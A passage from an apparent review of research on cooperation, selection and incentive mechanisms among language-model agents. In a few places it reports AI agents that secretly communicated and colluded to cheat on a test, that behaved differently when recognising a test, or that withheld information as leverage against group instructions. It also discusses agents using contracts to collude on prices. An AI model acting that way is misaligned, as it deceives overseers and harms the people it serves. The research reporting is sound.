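Population size is an unlikely cause. Chance affects outcomes less in a large population, so the better-paid attitude should take over more reliably. In nine of Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations without errors, cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so selection in a very large population would eliminate aggression from any starting mix. In the other three, all with Gemini models, aggression could persist only if it started with a large enough share of the population. That share is about 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt and no neutral agents.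 Replacing the 12 agents with 512 should therefore have made the results in pairs more cooperative.

GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both studies, so the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict either. When it wrote strategies for pairs from a direct prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of balanced runs. In groups of 64 playing the public goods game, users of its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population by the end.

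Group size is a better explanation, because Willis and colleagues varied it while holding the population, models, instructions, copying rule and number of rounds constant. Increasing it from 4 to 64 lowered both welfare and the share of collective-minded agents in all three games. But it can't be the whole explanation, since selection worked against the collective instruction in two of the three games even in groups of four. The experiments in pairs also used games 50 times as long, and each agent knew exactly what its partner had done. Nobody has yet run the same strategies in pairs, fours and larger groups with everything else held constant. The public goods game as set up here couldn't be played in pairs, because a contributor would get its whole unit back and there would be no dilemma.

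Premise 4 is thus mostly false for model-written strategies in long two-agent games, but mostly true in large anonymous groups. The assistants on the shared service are in such a group.

### Models that choose each move

In the simulations above, the models reasoned before play began. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros instead had models choose each move during play, knowing the chance that each round would be the last. The population had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten coded strategies, such as tit for tat and Grim, and two each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. After every agent had played every other, the researchers multiplied the number of copies of each type by the square of its average score relative to the other types, then rounded the result. This happened four times.

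After each round, a match continued with probability δ, which was set to 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With the standard payoffs, Grim can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.5, and the results were consistent with that threshold. At 0.9, GPT-4o mini went from two copies to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two, while a program that worked out its partner's strategy went from two to seven. At 0.75, no type gained or lost a copy. The rounding may partly explain this stability, because a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third.

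At a δ of 0.25, Gemini went from two copies to sixteen. The other eight agents at the end were playing suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection. Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves, down from 85% at a δ of 0.9, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and was eliminated after two phases. The two models had almost the same average score per move over the tournament, 2.21 and 2.17, probably because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when some agents still cooperated, while Gemini's average includes later phases among defectors. Selection depends on how agents score relative to others present at the same time, so GPT-4o mini could score well in the early phases and still be eliminated.

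The agents' understanding mattered in this experiment, because Gemini spread by recognising when cooperation no longer benefited it. When three models later played mostly one another at a δ of 0.9, the same understanding led Gemini to cooperate in 92% of its moves. The evidence is limited because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Chance may explain the smaller changes in the number of copies, but it probably doesn't explain the rise from two to sixteen.

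In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units and alternated between giving and receiving, with changing partners. The donor saw information about the recipient's reputation, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the half of the agents with the most units survived, and new agents wrote strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

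OpenAI's models therefore did worst in that experiment, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison of newer models. Company rankings from one game and generation of models don't seem to carry over to the next.

### Higher stakes and stronger selection

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are best, but it does affect selection if agents copy each other more readily when payoffs differ more. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen in a population of 100 agents that could always cooperate, always defect, play tit for tat or play win-stay, lose-shift. With tiny payoffs, all four strategies coexisted, largely by chance. As payoffs grew, constant defection took over almost completely.

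They then had five language models play 10,000 ten-round games, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Overall, the models did the opposite and defected less as payoffs grew. At multipliers of 0.25 or more, 26 to 31% of their games resembled constant defection, compared with 45 to 100% in the evolutionary calculation. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 produced most of the overall trend. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%.

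This doesn't refute the evolutionary prediction, because no model in the experiment was under selection. Han and colleagues therefore describe the gap without treating it as a test. The simulation of 512 users comes closer to a test. Under its copying rule, making users four times as sensitive to payoffs has the same effect as multiplying all fitness differences by four. This change reduced the collective-minded share in the public goods game at both group sizes. So a model may cooperate more when the stakes are higher, while selection among the strategies that models write favours selfish instructions more strongly.

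### Limits of the method

Most of these simulations don't let selection act on individual strategies. Willis and colleagues chose this design in the 2025 study because they wanted to measure the typical effect of a prompt. But if one of the 25 aggressive strategies is an excellent exploiter, it can't spread on its own, because an agent that copies the aggressive attitude gets one of the 25 at random. Better strategies can't appear later either, though users of real assistants could ask for a new one when the old one stops working. In García and van Veelen's simulations, how long a population cooperated depended mainly on which new variants appeared and how often, so the missing new strategies may determine the long-run result.

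The researchers also set the initial level of aggression. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to provide an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could share or hide their findings, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering. The simulation therefore shows what happens to aggressive strategies once someone has obtained them, not how readily a model would supply them.

An instruction may not produce the behaviour it names. In the payoff-scaling study, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, at every payoff scale. Willis and colleagues guarded against this by using four words for each attitude and checking how each set of strategies behaved. Even so, in the resource game, strategies written under the word "collective" behaved more like the selfish ones than like the rest of their own set, for all three models.

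The models were also familiar with the games. Even when the prompt disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a negotiation, they recognised its structure and wrote strategies from the game-theory literature. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that behaviour in such well-known games may not carry over to more complex situations, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It also warns that an agent that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it failed to see how to exploit its partner. This is a real concern for the 512-user simulation, which used small models at low reasoning effort to save money. More capable models might write strategies that are better at exploiting partners or better at reciprocating cooperation.

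A population of agents can also change without selection, because of how new agents are created. If a model tends to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, generosity will rise over the generations even if generous agents earn no more than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge their design can't rule this out. Repeating the experiment with survivors picked at random would show how much change occurs without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran this control in their own simulation of agents solving arithmetic problems. The agents' accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs the rise could have been due to chance.

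The experiments on pairs avoid the problem because no model rewrites anything after the simulation starts, and the 512-user simulation avoids it because mutations are equally likely in either direction. The rise in cooperation among Claude agents in the donation game most needs such a control, since each generation of newcomers wrote new strategies.

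## The gap between endorsing a norm and acting on it

An assistant on the shared service may write that everyone ought to limit their requests, and then send as many as it can. Premise 1 is only that agents know cooperation pays. An agent that also thinks cooperation is the right rule for everyone can still defect, and what would stop it depends on why it defects.

### What it means to accept a norm

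In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), an influential account of norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people who accept a norm prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. Someone waiting for a bus may therefore stop queuing once everyone else rushes for the door, even though she still accepts the norm of queuing.

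*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites Bicchieri's point that norms can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where more than one outcome is an equilibrium. The loyal agents described earlier are an example. They count defecting on one of their own kind as a loss of 3 points, so when goals are hidden, cooperating is their best choice only if at least half the population will cooperate. If they counted it as a loss of only 1 point, defecting on a cooperator would be worth 4 points and cooperating 3, so they would defect even when certain that their partner would cooperate.

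An agent can endorse a norm and still break it for several reasons, each of which suggests a different remedy. It may give the norm some weight but care more about what it would lose by complying, or doubt that the others will comply. It may judge that it should cooperate but fail to act on that judgement. Or its training may have rewarded conduct that differs from what it learned to call right.

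| Why the agent breaks the norm | What should make it comply |
|---|---|
| **Everyone shares the gain, but it bears the cost** | Paying it to comply or penalising it for defecting |
| **It doubts that others will comply** | Evidence that they do |
| **It doesn't turn its judgement into action** | Explicit steps to follow |
| **Training rewarded something else** | Training that rewards compliance |

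### A shared gain at a private cost

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pot that grew by 60%. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Before contributing, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or a group without sanctions. The prompts gave the agents no goal and suggested no norm.

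The table compares two conventional models with several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
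| **o1-preview** (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. o1-mini justified its choice in explicitly selfish terms, writing that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at medium effort, and it contributed more on average at higher effort settings.

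Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, isolated the effect of reasoning by varying it within one model, since different models also differ in many other ways. GPT-4o cooperated less in a public goods game when they prompted it to reason step by step or to reflect before choosing. This suggests that working through the payoffs can itself make a model less cooperative.

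Neither study shows that the free-riders had endorsed a norm of contributing. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) built a norm into the situation by recasting the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as business decisions, such as whether to report earnings truthfully to a partner under a signed contract or to train an AI model on data that violates users' privacy. Each model played against a program that always cooperated or one that always defected.

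All nine models cooperated more under the moral framing than in a plain version of the games, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, DeepSeek-R1's from 1% to 15%, and Qwen3-235B's from 0% to 8%. Because the programs never reacted to what the model did, cooperating lowered the model's payoff in every round and brought no later benefit. As a result, the models that defected most earned the most.

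All nine models cooperated less in runs where the game would end early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. According to premise 5, an agent that must persist to achieve its aims should behave this way. The result doesn't show that the models had such aims, since the prompts stated none.

### Doubt about the others

Backmann and colleagues stress that no model behaved morally throughout, but their average score penalises defection even against defectors, which Bicchieri's account would not. Half of the opponents always defected, so an agent that kept the norm only with partners that kept it would cooperate a little over half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 56% of the time under the moral framing, and its opponent's behaviour predicted its choices better than any other factor. Much of its defection may therefore have been a response to defectors. It didn't strictly reciprocate,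 though, since its moves matched its opponent's previous move only about 76% of the time.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured doubt more directly in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* by having each agent predict the others' contributions before making its own. Groups of ten played ten rounds of a public goods game in which the pot tripled. Some groups included one or two programs that gave everything they had in every round. Without these programs, contributions started at about 55% of each agent's wealth and then declined. With one program, contributions roughly held steady, and with two, they rose.

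Hu and colleagues argue that the ordinary agents had nevertheless become more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride. With two exemplary members in the group, the agents' predictions fell by 5 percentage points relative to what the others actually gave, and their contributions fell by 4 points relative to those predictions. However, arithmetic alone could explain both falls. In a group without exemplary members, agents on average give exactly as much as the others do. Once two members give 100%, the ordinary agents must on average give less than the others in their group. If the ordinary agents give 59%, the others average 68%, and the gap is 9 points, the same as the two falls combined. The figures therefore don't show that good examples made anyone more selfish.

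After the tenth round, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Earlier experience with exemplary members made no significant difference overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous whatever its history. GPT-4.1 gave little, and gave more only if it had played alongside two exemplary members in a group where everyone could see each contribution.

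Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without internalising a norm. But an agent that had accepted the norm in Bicchieri's sense might behave the same way, since it had no reason to expect the strangers to contribute. Researchers could test this by telling the agents that these strangers usually give everything. The agents should then contribute if only doubt had held them back, but not if they were free-riding.

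Agreeing on a rule may reduce doubt. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), agents harvested a shared stock of fish and could give up some of their earnings to punish one another. In some runs they voted each round on a rule for the group, and in some they saw what other agents earned and could imitate the successful ones. With neither voting nor imitation, groups lasted 16 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. They lasted 18 rounds with only imitation, 27 with only voting, and about 23 with both.

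Seeing who earned most thus seems to have undone part of the benefit of an agreed rule. This matters for premise 3, because users who copy successful assistants rely on the same information. Voting helped some models more than others, and groups of GPT-4o agents that could only vote lasted just 17 rounds. Agents can learn from a vote which rule the others endorse, but not whether they will follow it.

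### Judgement without action

If an agent loses nothing by helping, the burden of helping can't explain why it withholds help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, set up such a situation and told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Agents could request pieces and send copies for free, and a sender kept its own copy. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted each task when ready completed about 204 tasks.

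To locate the failures, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the system made all the requests, the agents still had to answer them. If the system answered all the requests, the agents still had to make them and submit the finished tasks. The researchers then tried three remedies in normal play:

- They told agents the steps to take: request what you need, send what others request and submit when ready.
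- They paid the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared.
- They hid what the other agents had earned.

The first three columns of figures show output as a percentage of the simple program's output. The last three show the change in output from normal play.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit steps | Sharing bonus | Earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
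| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% | +22% |
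| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% | +114% |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did well when the system answered requests for them and badly when they had to answer requests themselves. They could do the tasks but didn't reliably help others do theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, since it shared readily but was poor at requesting or submitting.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit steps help models that lack competence and small bonuses help models that don't cooperate. Their results only partly support this. o3 was the only model that gained more from the bonus than from the steps. GPT-5-mini failed mainly at sharing, yet its output doubled when the researchers spelled out what to do, which left the payoffs unchanged. Its failure looks more like trouble turning a goal into action than unwillingness to accept a loss.

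The bonus almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. In its private notes, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, calling one piece a "great bargaining chip", which may explain the increase. When other agents also bargain, withholding information can help an agent get something in return, even though sending it carries no penalty. But the agents' instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, and bargaining slowed the group down.

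The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld help is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in normal play but 77% when the system made the requests. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it was ready to complete, down from 95%, so the automated requests may have overloaded it. The effect of hiding earnings is also hard to interpret, because the researchers removed the agents' records of their earlier thoughts at the same time.

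### Training that rewarded something else

The management scholar Steven Kerr described a common cause of such gaps in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. Its professors can believe in good teaching and still neglect it, because their careers depend on publications.

A developer can make the same mistake by rewarding a model for approved answers in one part of training and for high scores in another. The model may then learn to say that cooperation is right but defect when it can win points by doing so. The clearest evidence that training can produce this gap between what a model says and what it does comes from Piche and colleagues, whose models reported their hands honestly and still demanded all the coins. Brennan and colleagues' lineage model also shows how later rewards can erode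 conduct that earlier rewards established.

Training might explain o1-mini's free-riding and o3's bargaining, though none of the experiments on these models tested this. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, which might teach a model to maximise whatever quantity the prompt mentions. But Li and Shirado made GPT-4o less cooperative with a prompt alone, so a model doesn't need special training to become less cooperative.

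Anagnou and Salge propose comparing a model before and after a given stage of training. They cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models gave up correct answers to agree with a simulated group. Training the models to follow instructions reduced this tendency sharply in two model families and slightly in two others. A similar comparison in a public goods game could show which stage of training makes a model free-ride.

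### Cooperation that incentives don't explain

Models can also cooperate when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group failed to raise 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability. Reaching the target was worthwhile for the group only when that probability was at least 50%.

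Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models which paid more on average, contributing an equal share and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually answered correctly and changed their answer when the risk changed which option paid more, but their contributions hardly changed. A strongly risk-averse player could also answer and play like this, so the contributions at zero risk are better evidence that models contribute by default.

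That default depends partly on the stated goal. When the prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 21 units to almost none, and Gemini's fell from 20 to about 1. Grok 4.20 still contributed 37. Claude's and Gemini's earlier contributions may therefore reflect how they interpreted a game with no stated goal.

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. Groups of its copies reached the target in only 2% of games, although every group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous moves.

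Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six who all play together, selection favoured Qwen, because a player who contributes less than the rest of the group always earns more than they do. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which almost always contributed exactly an equal share. Like tit for tat, an agent that cooperates out of habit can spread even though others outscore it within a group.

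Agents have also risked failing their own tasks to help one another outside such games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident at OpenAI in which agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate and cooperated to cheat on a test, to the detriment of the people running it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents often risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others were pressured by their peers.

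METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three explanations that Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, presents as untested hypotheses. Training to be agreeable may have made the agents easy to persuade, they may have picked up patterns of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded shared success. If the last explanation is right, the agents were helpful because of past rewards, even if nothing rewarded them for it at the time.

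### What stated reasons can show

In several of these experiments, the agents' written reasons fit their behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups that became more cooperative appealed to cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups that drifted into defection. The defecting groups more often appealed to equilibrium strategies and free-riding. But a justification that fits a model's choice, such as the self-interested reasons models gave in CoopEval, may not have caused that choice.

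A lack of selfish reasoning doesn't show that an agent is cooperative. Yadav and colleagues searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes but only 0.1% of o3-mini's, although both models did badly when their main job was to answer requests. A search for set phrases can miss an agent that withholds information without explaining why, and it can't detect one that loses track of its requests.

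A model's stated reason is more useful as a prediction to test. If o3 withheld information to trade it, a bonus for sharing should have made it share more, and the bonus did improve its results more than anything else the researchers tried. GPT-5-mini also wrote about trades and leverage, though about half as often as o3. If bargaining had been its main reason for withholding, the bonus should have helped it more than a list of steps, but the list helped more. The two models seem to have had different problems even though their notes used similar language.

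Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. They would therefore look for norms in what agents do. Their main test is to remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the shared behaviour disappears. If it does, the agents' reactions to one another were sustaining it. If it persists, it may be a norm the agents have internalised or a habit each brought from its training.

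## Rules of interaction under which selection rewards cooperation

The operator of a platform where agents meet can change what the agents gain by cooperating, even without controlling their training or aims. Premise 4, that defectors spread, holds where agents meet once, at random and as strangers. If any of these conditions changes, selection may favour cooperators.

### Nowak's five conditions

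*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reduced the main exceptions to five short formulas. A cooperator gives up *c* points to give its partner a larger benefit of *b* points. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing, while a defector that meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If agents meet at random, cooperators average 1 point less than defectors in any mix and die out. The table gives the conditions under which cooperators can survive, where δ is the continuation probability, as before.

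| What helps cooperators | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Possible counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relatedness, *r*** | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* above 1/3 | Agents that deal mostly with copies of themselves |
| **Repeated meetings, δ** | δ > *c*/*b* | δ above 1/3 | Assistants that keep their identities and meet again |
| **Reputation, *q*** | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* above 1/3 | A platform that shows each agent's record |
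| **Networks with *k* neighbours each** | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 neighbours | Agents with a few fixed partners |
| **Competition between *m* groups of up to *n* members** | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *m* above *n*/2 | Companies whose whole fleets of agents compete |

In biology, *r* is the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is a half for brothers and an eighth for cousins. With these payoffs, selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. *r* works like the index of assortativity, σ, which had to exceed the same threshold.

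Many AI agents are copies of the same model, but as with σ, that alone doesn't make *r* high. The value of *r* also depends on what users copy. If they copy instructions, two copies of one model with opposite instructions don't count as relatives. A company whose agents share an instruction and deal mainly with one another comes closest to meeting this condition.

Agents that meet repeatedly can reciprocate, and reputation has a similar effect among strangers. If each agent knows its partner's record with probability *q* and refuses to help known defectors, a lone defector among such agents averages 3(1 − *q*) points, which is less than the cooperators' 2 when *q* exceeds one-third.

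Both conditions require agents that others can recognise later. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. A platform could instead attach the record to the user or company behind the agent.

On a network, cooperators can survive in clusters where they mostly help one another. Each incurs the cost of helping once per neighbour, so cooperation needs a larger benefit when agents have more neighbours. A benefit of *b* = 3 would be enough for agents in a supply chain that deal only with the firm above and the firm below, but not for an assistant that shares a service with hundreds of others.

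In Nowak's model of group competition, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each split eliminates another group. If companies each run up to 1,000 agents and the benefit of cooperating is three times its cost, selection would favor cooperation only with more than 500 competing companies, so few markets would qualify. This threshold assumes that selection is weak and splits are rare.

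Relatedness, networks and group competition let cooperators spread from any starting share once their conditions hold. Repeated meetings and reputation only make cooperation stable once it is common. Under these two rules, cooperators spread only if their share exceeds (1 − *z*)/(2*z*), where *z* is δ for repeated meetings and *q* for reputation. This threshold is half the population if *z* is 0.5 and about 6% if it is 0.9.

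### Four mechanisms for agents that reason

Nowak's agents follow fixed strategies, but a language model has to notice that a change in the rules has made cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues built the CoopEval benchmark to find out whether models do. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions across four social dilemmas:

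- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A public goods game with three players.
- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 points more and the dearer one 2 points less.

The models played each game in its plain form and with four mechanisms, which changed the rules but not the models' goals:

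- **Repetition.** The same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Each agent gets a new partner every round and can see that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of theirs in turn.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a mediator choose their move, and they know in advance what it will do in every case.
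- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

In mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on which one to use.

A mediator can help by cooperating for both agents if both delegate, and defecting for an agent that delegates alone. With the standard payoffs, each agent gets 3 points if both delegate. An agent that delegates alone gets what it would have got by defecting, so an agent that would otherwise defect risks nothing by delegating.

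A contract can reverse premise 2, that a defector earns more than the cooperator it meets. Suppose the contract requires each agent to give 3 points to a partner that cooperates. Two cooperators' transfers cancel out, so each keeps 3 points. An agent that defects on a cooperator ends up with 2 points (5 − 3), and the cooperator with 3 (0 + 3). An agent that wants only points now does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

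Selection favours agents that use either device. Let *x* be the share of agents that accept the contract or delegate to the mediator, and suppose the others always defect and refuse both. Agents in the first group earn 3 points from one another and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2*x*, while the others earn 1. The first group therefore spreads from any starting share, as the loyal agents with visible goals do, but its members don't need to see anyone's goals.

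Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, as they would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the better outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough δ. The equilibrium in each case is subgame perfect, meaning that no agent would gain by departing from its strategy at any point, even after someone else has defected, so any threat of punishment is credible.

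For reputation, the full theorem requires an unlimited record that shows more than a partner's own past actions. If agents see only those actions, they can't tell whether the partner defected to exploit someone or to punish an earlier defector. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but agents might not benefit from carrying out the punishment that supports it. The same weaker guarantee applies to the short records that the models saw in the experiments.

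### Scores before and after selection

In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. The middle column shows the average score in a population with equal numbers of each of the six models. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics starting from that mix.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
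|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.321 | Not tested |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 0.227 | Not tested |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The others exploited it, so it scored −0.132, worse than if everyone had defected. Selection then eliminated it, as premise 4 predicts.

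With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead rewarded cooperation. The clearest case is the repeated public goods game, where each player gets 1 point if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. An equal mix of the models averaged 1.17, partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often withheld their contribution in the first round. Selection raised the average to 1.50. In the resulting population, Claude and the two versions of Gemini earned between 1.49 and 1.50, while the other three models earned between 1.24 and 1.31. As with tit for tat, the cooperative models gained because they scored well when they played one another.

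The models' stated reasons fit the idea that they cooperated because it raised their own payoffs. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, checked their written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. With the mechanisms in place, the most common were the model's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. Models almost never mentioned social norms or a wish for equal payoffs. The newer models defected without the mechanisms, which also supports this interpretation.

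In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. But a contract can divide the gains unevenly. With contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than under equal cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between repeats.

Reputation worked worst, even though it can support cooperation in theory. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought an agent little benefit. In their reasoning, they also mentioned uncertainty about the other players far more often than under the other mechanisms. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a contract states the changed incentives outright, while an agent has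 to interpret a history. The version of reputation that gave agents more information may have done worse because the extra information distracted them. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions, which gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good conduct.

### How robust the result is

CoopEval's selection acted on six fixed models, with no mutations or new entrants. This matters most for repetition, because in the evolutionary models described earlier, cooperation collapsed once variants that didn't retaliate had spread. A simulation without new variants can't show whether a score of 0.992 would last. Contracts should be less vulnerable, as long as someone enforces the payments, because they don't rely on the agents' willingness to retaliate. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a harder test, in which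 such mechanisms face attackers in a simulated marketplace whose prompts are optimised to defeat them.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract if every other agent will reject it and defect. The simulations started from an equal mix that included models ready to cooperate, so they don't show how a population of committed defectors would start to cooperate. With a good mediator or contract, selection can favour cooperation once two willing agents meet, whereas with repetition, reciprocators must first exceed a minimum share of the population.

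The effect of selection under reputation is unknown. For the other mechanisms, the researchers could use the results of separate matches to calculate how any mix of models would do. Under reputation, an agent's results depend on everyone its partners have met, so that method doesn't work. Selection might improve results under reputation, as it did under repetition, or it might favour the models that exploit trusting partners.

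Mediation and contracts also need someone to enforce them. Wyse and colleagues studied this problem in a board game where two copies of one model need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, the agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break the promise. In others, they negotiated a contract before the first move, which the game enforced with the help of a separate judge model. The agents cooperated more under these contracts than they did through ordinary trading.

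*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace experiment with 18 agents in which costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints both did worse than a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade. The paper also shows why it matters who writes the rules. In an experiment at Anthropic, competing agents set up a performance tournament and the losers stood down, but the eventual winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

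Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude. In the traveller's dilemma, one of the dilemmas they study, full cooperation means that both sellers name the highest price, at their customers' expense, as with the pricing algorithms described earlier. A platform that lets sellers' agents sign contracts with one another might therefore need to forbid contracts about prices.

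### Programs that condition on each other's code

Agents that can read each other's code may be able to sustain cooperation in a single round, without a mediator or an enforcer. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program that reads the other's program before it moves. Suppose both submit a program that compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 points. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

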